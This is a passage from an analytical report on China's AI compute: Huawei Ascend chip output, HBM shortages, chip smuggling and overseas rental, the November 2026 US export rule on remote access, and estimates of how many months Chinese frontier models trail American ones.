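| Ascend 950DT | end of 2026 or early 2027 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 108 |
| Ascend 960DT | 2027 (planned) | 2,000 | 9.6 | 259 |

The 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H200 and the same memory bandwidth as an H20. If Huawei delivers the 960DT as described, it will match the H200's arithmetic speed and have twice its memory bandwidth. Huawei expects to have the 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of the original plan, according to Ma (2026), *China's chip push gains momentum*, in the state-run Global Times. Nvidia's newer B300 already has almost seven times the 4-bit speed of the 950DT.

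The 950PR and 950DT contain the same processor but different memory. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would supply two memories of its own design, HiBL 1.0 for prefill and HiZQ 2.0 for more demanding work, and called both HBM. Epoch AI doubts that HiBL 1.0, the 950PR's memory, is HBM. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, and in a picture that apparently shows the chip, the memory is too far from the processor to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used something closer to phone memory, which CXMT could already make in quantity. That would let Huawei sell the 950PR for prefill, where slow memory does less harm, and save its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

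SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures the processors. Export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits with light. SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and leaves more room for error. Its N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent.

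SMIC also gets fewer working processors from each wafer. Defects fall more or less evenly across the silicon, so a large die is more likely to have one. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 per cent for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, and calculates that an AI chip of 800 square millimetres made on the same line would have a yield of 12 per cent. By the same method, the yield would be 18 per cent for the 910C's dies, at about 665 square millimetres, and 35 per cent for the 950's, at about 400. Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller for this reason.

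In 2024 and 2025, Huawei drew on more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC had made for it in breach of the export controls. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to replace these dies. They estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and that a small share of this would yield over a million Ascend dies. Huawei would then need memory to go with them.

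### Where the memory comes from

Much of China's HBM has come from a stockpile. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks of foreign HBM that reached China, including 11.4 million that Samsung supplied directly. Seven million of the stacks arrived in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 rule and its full compliance date. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

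CXMT is supposed to fill the gap but is not yet doing so. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 28 October 2026) cites two people familiar with the company's plans, who said that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E chips met specifications, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. At 25 per cent, CXMT has to make nearly three times as many chips as SK Hynix for each usable one. One of the sources also said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and that limited production would start within two months. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays a report that small-scale production has begun and that CXMT plans a large expansion in 2027. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November.

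Downing also reports that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. Faisal (2026) reports in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* that Huawei engineers are due to present a custom design in February 2027 with a 4,096-bit interface, twice the width of HBM4. The design bonds five whole wafers before cutting them, which allows very dense connections but makes it impossible to discard bad dies before bonding. A conference paper is evidence that Huawei can make such a stack, but producing it in volume is much harder.

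Huawei may also be unable to rely on Chinese memory for its next flagship. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei had told some customers the 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Both memory makers say they comply with the US controls.

Prices are consistent with a severe shortage. Reuters found that Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers had raised prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, citing tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Even the 910C, an older chip that would normally get cheaper, rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000, TrendForce reports. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that sales at Cambricon, Huawei's best-known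 domestic rival, fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by asking how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Source of memory | Chip | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled before 2026 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
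| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, up from about 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in computing power is larger, with 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

Other estimates look very different, largely because they are counts of different things. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026, and only 250,000 to 300,000 if it depended on CXMT. They assumed that every chip would need HBM, whereas half of Epoch AI's total is the 950PR. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies. That number is close to Epoch AI's, but it is a count of dies, and a 910C contains two, so it could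 mean as few as 800,000 chips.

Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM now looks too high. Epoch AI assumed that CXMT would use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026 and that the smaller XMC would add a tenth as much. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relays a Korean report that CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production in 2026, and the autumn reports describe only limited production. If none of those 240,000 chips are made in 2026, Huawei's total falls to about 1.26 million chips, or 760,000 H100-equivalents. That is 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's output instead of 3.8 per cent, so the comparison hardly changes.

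### Training on Chinese chips

The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that the leading Chinese developers still do most of their training on Nvidia hardware and use domestic chips more for running finished models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That order equals half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

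Buying Huawei's 950DT for inference makes economic sense. Epoch AI assumes it costs about $20,000, compared with $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which has twice the memory bandwidth. At these prices, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, although the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar.

DeepSeek has also tried to train on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help with a model called R2, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues say the attempt delayed DeepSeek's next model.

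Software is a large part of the difficulty. A developer describes a model in a general programming framework, and another layer of software turns each operation into efficient instructions for a particular chip. Developers of the largest models have used Nvidia's version, CUDA, for many years, while Huawei's, CANN, is much less mature. A missing or slow operation that would go unnoticed in a small test can hold up thousands of chips in a training run.

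Companies that only want to run a model face similar problems. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) examines vLLM-Ascend, an add-on that lets vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, work on Huawei's Ascend chips. The add-on replaces or rewrites large parts of vLLM. Only some of the features available on Nvidia chips work on Ascend, and these vary by version. A company that wants to serve a new kind of model may have to wait for someone to write the missing code.

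Developers can train some models entirely on Ascend. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes one that interprets and generates images. The chips offered a different set of ready-made operations from Nvidia's, and some of the optimised ones required inputs in a different form. Each process needed its own folder for temporary code, because otherwise several would write the same files at once. Memory capacity was the main constraint on the training set-up, so the team had to store fewer intermediate results. The team solved these ordinary engineering problems, but a frontier language model needs far more chips working together, which the R2 attempt failed to achieve.

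Newer hardware may make training easier. Unlike earlier Ascend chips, the 950 supports the programming style that CUDA uses. Huawei is also connecting more chips in a system due at the end of 2026, which links up to 8,192 of them, although data travelling between distant chips has to pass through shared connections that may be congested. According to brokers' research summarised by CFi.CN, several developers have tested the 950DT and confirmed that it can support training of models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters. This is weak evidence, because the summary doesn't name the developers or describe a completed training run.

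### Whether memory, processors or software is the main limit

Memory is currently the main limit on how many AI chips China can make. Patel and colleagues estimated that if China had enough HBM for all the processors it could manufacture, it could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. The estimate depends on their forecast for SMIC, and Huawei has since partly worked around the shortage with the 950PR. But rising prices and CXMT's decision to start production at such poor yields suggest that HBM is still scarce. Beijing has also asked Washington to ease export controls on HBM.

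Processors will matter more as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI compares Nvidia with a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte, so its total computing output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to shrink to 11-fold, while its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte grows to 9-fold because its processors improve faster. Nvidia's total computing output would still be about 100 times Huawei's.

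More memory would therefore help Huawei a great deal, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. In one of Epoch AI's scenarios, Huawei obtains ten times as much HBM through smuggling in 2028 as it does from domestic supply, and its output is still only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. These projections are uncertain, partly because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its chips will have, but Huawei would remain far behind even if they were wrong by a factor of two or three.

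Software limits what developers can do with the chips they already have. DeepSeek had Ascends for R2, and extra HBM production would not have fixed the failed run. Software also affects speed. SemiAnalysis tested two serving programs on the same Nvidia system and got 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one and 9,228 with the other, according to Epoch AI. Export controls can do little to stop Chinese engineers from writing better software, because they can do it without importing anything. The controls may even speed up the work, since developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a reason to help Huawei improve CANN.

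The value of easing HBM controls therefore depends on when Washington does it. In 2026 and 2027, foreign HBM would let Huawei finish processors that SMIC can already make. If CXMT's expansion goes to plan, this concession will be worth less to China by 2028, and China will gain more from access to better chipmaking machines.

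## How Chinese developers get American chips

Domestic chips are scarce and hard to train AI models on, so Chinese developers still depend on American ones. A developer has access to a chip if it can run its own work on it, regardless of who owns the chip or where it is. Chinese developers get access to American chips in four ways: they can use chips they bought before a ban, buy others under licence, obtain smuggled chips, or remotely rent chips in data centres abroad.

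In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that the total computing power available to Chinese companies, including domestic chips, was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. American chips made up about two-thirds of that total, and rented American chips alone made up more than a third of it.

### Chips bought before a ban

A new export control generally doesn't affect chips that have already arrived, so the buyer can train on them for as long as they last. ChinaTalk uses mostly Epoch AI's sales data to estimate what Chinese companies bought legally.

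| Chip | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The total is about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. This is the most reliable of the estimates because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Most of the uncertainty is about the A100, because Nvidia sold it worldwide but designed the later chips for China.

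Almost half of this computing power is in H20s, which are better suited to inference. The H800s are the best of these chips for training. If a single developer ran all 116,000 H800s for 90 days at 35 per cent of their peak performance, they would provide about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three-fifths of Grok 4's training compute. But many companies share them, and DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048. The stock also becomes less useful as chips fail and faster ones are released.

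### Chips bought under licence

Since January 2026 a Chinese company has been able to buy an H200 if BIS approves the export. The rule allowing these sales (Federal Register, 2026) requires the company receiving the chips to screen its remote users, so that it doesn't pass the computing power on to a prohibited customer.

Licences reportedly allow each customer to buy at most 75,000 H200s (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). In 90 days, that many chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20 times. But ChinaTalk counted no H200s in its April total because the orders were still unconfirmed, and Beijing has been reluctant to let companies accept the chips.

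### Diverted chips

US law makes it a crime to send a controlled chip to China without a licence, but Chinese law doesn't ban selling one there, so sellers advertise fairly openly and researchers can study the market. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' descriptions of their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Its central estimate was that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from under 20,000 to about 800,000.

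The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), calculates the number of chips diverted to China in two ways. On the export side, Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations by the end of 2025. It lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips, and the result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, added an allowance for chips that bypass the sellers, and got about 700,000. Combining the two results gave a median of 660,000.

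ChinaTalk's median is 452,000, well within Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This agreement is weaker evidence because both estimates draw on CNAS's work. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method for the Chinese market. These models are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when one prosecution became public.

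Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify likely buyers, including universities and research institutes.

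Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of allegations. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, one of its employees and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion to China. The co-founder and the broker pleaded not guilty, but the broker signed a plea agreement in September, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026). Epoch AI notes that the indictment alleges that most of the servers in the scheme were diverted to China, but gives a specific figure for only $510 million worth that arrived there.

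The other case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Journalists found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI treats the gap of about 50,000 as an allegation, and its model includes the possibility that none of the missing processors went to China.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, American agents inspected a site in Singapore that month, and the Justice Department then took over the investigation. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive to the Super Micro case and alleged that he had worked on Megaspeed's behalf. They have not charged Megaspeed itself. If the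 allegation is true, Epoch AI's list may count some chips twice, because it treated the buyers in the two cases as separate companies.

Nvidia denies knowing about any diversion. Jensen Huang, who resigned as its chief executive in November, told Congress that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after eleven hours of questioning he acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

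If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, China has enough smuggled chips for three Grok-sized training runs at once. But the chips are scattered among many owners and Nvidia doesn't service them, so ChinaTalk is unsure how many work in large clusters. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000, about the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. Smuggling can therefore equip a serious Chinese developer, but there is little public evidence of a smuggled cluster large enough to match the biggest American runs.

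### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, and repeated this position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Restrictions on certain users, such as companies under sanctions, still applied.

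Chinese companies used this freedom on a large scale. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new computing power in contracts of five to seven years, and describes deals by the Shanghai startup INF Tech and by Tencent. Ainauten's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a larger project for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which the Singapore company Aolani Cloud buys the chips and runs them in Malaysia.

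The table shows how much training each deal would allow in 90 days, assuming every chip is an Nvidia Blackwell B200 running at 35 per cent of its peak 16-bit throughput.

| Customer | Chips | Where | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | about 2,300 | Indonesia | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent | 15,000 | Japanese cloud provider | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| ByteDance (planned) | about 36,000 | Malaysia | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

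Tan writes that INF Tech has enough chips to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. This is true of the largest American models, since Grok 4 took about 35 times as much compute as INF Tech's chips could supply in 90 days. But DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro with less compute than INF Tech could get in that time. In 90 days, ByteDance's cluster could supply enough compute for more than 20 pre-training runs the size of V4-Pro's, or almost half of what Grok 4 took.

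No one knows how many chips Chinese companies rent in total. ChinaTalk estimated the size of known clusters, allowed for undiscovered ones, and arrived at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. King used reported rentals to calculate a lower bound of about 670,000. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold worldwide and subtracted chips sold to China, chips whose owners don't rent them out, and chips reserved for American frontier developers. This left about 9 million that Chinese companies could conceivably rent. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound.

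Some of this computing power is not used to train Chinese models. Alibaba's first data centre in Malaysia served local companies, according to The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025). ChinaTalk also argues that network delays probably rule out large-scale training on rented chips, but this seems to overstate the problem. Delays would matter if chips in Malaysia had to exchange partial results with chips in China, but a developer that rents one large site only has to send its data and code there and copy the finished weights back.

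Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have done this and seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. The evidence that they used Blackwells, which they are not allowed to buy for use in China, is weaker. Tan mentions only Nvidia chips for these two companies, though he names Blackwells for INF Tech, which was training systems for finance and science. ByteDance's order shows that it wants Blackwells for its own work, but not that it has trained a particular model on them. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, but does not show which models were trained on them.

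### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the legal position with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The bureau says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The rule does not declare renting to be an export. It restricts the supply of chips according to what the data centre will do with them. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, in Macau or in another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of these places. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832,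 so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s.

A data centre can provide these customers with up to 757 H200s, or about 333 B200s, without a licence. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) supports the conversion from TPP to H200s, since it equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H200s.

This limit is low for training. With 758 H200s, pre-training DeepSeek-V3 would take almost five months, and V4-Pro would take about fourteen. A Grok-sized run would take 60 years. INF Tech's deal is about seven times the limit, Tencent's 45 times and ByteDance's 108 times.

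The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing one system among several buildings. It defines linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also applies when an operator starts serving Chinese customers with chips it obtained for someone else. This part of the rule doesn't cover HBM sold separately, because nobody can rent computing power from memory alone, but the December 2024 controls still apply to it.

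Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) also describes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on recommendations.

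Data centres that were already providing more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may face export restrictions.

### Doubts about enforcement

BIS will struggle to identify who is using the chips. The rule relies on what suppliers know about a data centre's customers, and Tan points out that shell companies can hide a customer's real owner. Government auditors have found that BIS already has too few resources to check physical exports. Much of the checking will therefore fall to data-centre operators, who lose business when they discover that a customer is Chinese. A developer might also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. This would work for experiments and inference, but slow connections between sites would make it poorly suited to training one large model.

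The legal basis is weakest for chips that are already abroad. Many operators bought them when BIS's published position was that renting was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable, so an operator might challenge them in court. But under the rule, an operator that ignores the deadline risks getting no more American chips. Stan reports that BIS may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions.

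The export controls probably also have a gap inside the United States. Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if its parent is foreign, so BIS has little power over what American data centres rent out. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by treating remote access as an export. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but it had not become law when Tan wrote in May 2026.

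Policy may change again before the deadline. On 20 November, Donald Trump said that his administration was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promised tremendous penalties. EconoTimes reports that he gave no details and had not yet briefed his officials.

### Whether renting defeats the controls

Supporters of limits on renting chips argue that it makes no sense to forbid the sale of a chip and then let the same customer use it over a network. This argument is strong for training, because a developer needs the chips only until the model is finished. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. A fast internet connection can carry them to China in a few hours, and the US government can't recover them by ending the lease.

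The argument for allowing rentals is that Washington can later cut off access. A data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer in a day, while a chip in Shanghai keeps working whatever the United States decides. Tan adds that American intelligence agencies may learn something about Chinese AI from customers of US cloud providers. He also warns that Washington can cut off access only once, because Chinese companies would then put more effort into replacing American chips.

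The value of being able to cut off rented chips depends on what the customer is using them for. Ending a lease stops inference immediately and ruins an unfinished training run, but it has no effect on models that have already been trained. Losing access would still hurt a leading developer fairly soon, because most of its computing goes into experiments and serving users, and its current model will be out of date within months.

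The United States also can't cut off access directly. Aolani Cloud owns the chips ByteDance uses and runs them in Malaysia, so Washington can only threaten it with penalties or refuse it new chips. An operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply, but one that is content with its current chips and has years left on a contract with a Chinese customer has much less reason to.

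Unlimited renting undermined the controls on training, since it gave Chinese companies more American computing power than legal purchases or smuggling and included chips they could not legally buy. But renting is easier to reverse than a sale, and the November rule uses this by letting BIS grant, refuse or decline to renew licences for individual data centres. It will become clearer whether this power works in practice after 17 February, when operators must have a licence, cut their Chinese customers back to the limit or risk losing future supplies.

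## Whether the controls have slowed Chinese frontier models

The controls have slowed Chinese developers if they reached a given capability later than they would have with free access to American chips. This delay is different from the gap between Chinese and American models. Suppose an American company releases a model in January and a Chinese company matches it six months later, in July. If the Chinese company would have needed until May even with all the chips it could pay for, the controls caused two months of that gap. If it lacked money or ideas rather than chips, the controls caused none of it.

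Researchers can measure the gap between US and Chinese models by testing them, but they can only infer how much the controls have slowed Chinese models, because that depends on what would have happened without the controls.

### What else held Chinese developers back

Chinese developers had much less money than American ones. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Chinese startups would have bought fewer chips than their American rivals under any rules. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes their shortage of computing power to both export controls and limited capital.

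Lack of money doesn't explain the whole shortage, though, because the richest Chinese companies could probably have afforded much more computing power than they got. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. If it spent half of that on Nvidia B300s, at the $40,000 each that Epoch AI assumes, it would get about 660,000 chips, each at least twice as fast as an H100. That is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, compared with ChinaTalk's April estimate of 2.8 million for all Chinese companies. This overstates how much Alibaba could add, because it has already spent some of the money on chips in ChinaTalk's total.

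American companies also pay researchers more. Epoch AI finds that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Higher pay might have kept American companies ahead without any controls.

Chinese developers also never faced the full effect of the controls, because they could use stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips. Estimates of China's share of computing power differ widely. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave China 14 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power, while Epoch AI's figure for the end of that year was just over 5 per cent. Beijing then added to the shortage by ordering a block on imports of the H200 in January 2026, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*.

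Comparing the years before and after the controls doesn't settle whether they slowed Chinese models, because we can't observe how China would have progressed without them. According to Stanford's index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, depending on the benchmark, and by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The controls were in force throughout, but the lead might have shrunk even faster without them.

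### The gap in months

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for the government. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results under the formula

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

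CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 on an ability scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and CAISI reports that interval as the gap.

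The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar method, but accounts for how well each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Before Epoch AI had scored Kimi K3, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated its position from early results in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another leading Chinese model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model only on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

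| Model | Test | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Maths, science, software and hacking | about 6 | CAISI |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
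| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 | CAISI |
| Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |

The two figures for Kimi K3 differ because the indexes measure different things. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, bases 58 per cent of its index on agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among K3's strengths. In Epoch AI's first tests on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

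Developers' own results tend to flatter their models. DeepSeek's published scores imply that V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and included some that are not public and so are harder to train for. On one of these, PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. But the same two models scored 98 and 99 per cent on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest.

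This is also a reason to be wary of gaps expressed as percentages. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap fell to a record low of about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. A difference in scores shrinks as both sides approach full marks, and it can't be converted into a lag in months.

CAISI has a possible conflict of interest because it is part of the department that writes the export controls. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap while CAISI's show a widening one. The British government's AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed, after being between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025. But the two institutes agree that Chinese models are behind. In their *UK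 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

All these figures measure how long ago an American model was as good as the Chinese one is now. scaling01 also estimates how long Chinese developers will take to match the best American model announced as of July, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Extending the Chinese trend gives March 2027, eleven months after the announcement, with a 90 per cent range of about 9 to 14 months. This gap is longer than the backward-looking ones because the best American models have recently improved faster. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi puts K3 at least four months behind, and more likely six, which is less than before, but adds that more progress now happens each month.

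Comparing release dates also understates the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. None of the estimates of the lead in months includes GPT-6, which OpenAI released later in the year.

Leaving aside the Artificial Analysis figure, the best Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind in mid-2026, and the gap was stable or narrowing slightly. Forecasts since the new rule on rented chips are more pessimistic about China. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure of up to nine months.

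### Delays and rationing

Chinese developers' accounts are more direct evidence of a slowdown, because developers can explain why a model is late. Tang Jie, of the Beijing developer Z.ai, said before K3's release that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. In October he listed high-end chips, basic model design and original research among the areas where China still has to catch up. Moonshot's president also described efficiency as a response to having too little compute.

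In November 2026 companies began to report specific effects. Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The same article reports that Alibaba said its cloud growth would slow for a year and not return to its earlier pace until 2028. Counterpoint Research analyst Wei Sun blames the export controls. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba also warned they might cut their expansion plans.

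EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) says that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. If these forecasts prove right, the delay to a single release would be as long as the gap measured in July.

Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports that users of DeepSeek's website and app began to hit limits on conversations on 15 November. It links the limits to a shortage of computing power, and adds that several developers are releasing new models more slowly and looking for growth in applications and other software built around their models.

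The rule on rented chips can't have caused DeepSeek's limits, because BIS issued it four days after them and gave existing data centres until February to comply. The limits more likely reflect older shortages and growing demand. Tencent and Alibaba have some reason to emphasise chip shortages, since investors may forgive a shortage caused by Washington more easily than a failed training run. But their statements about shortages carry legal and commercial risk for listed companies, and several developers reported trouble in the same month.

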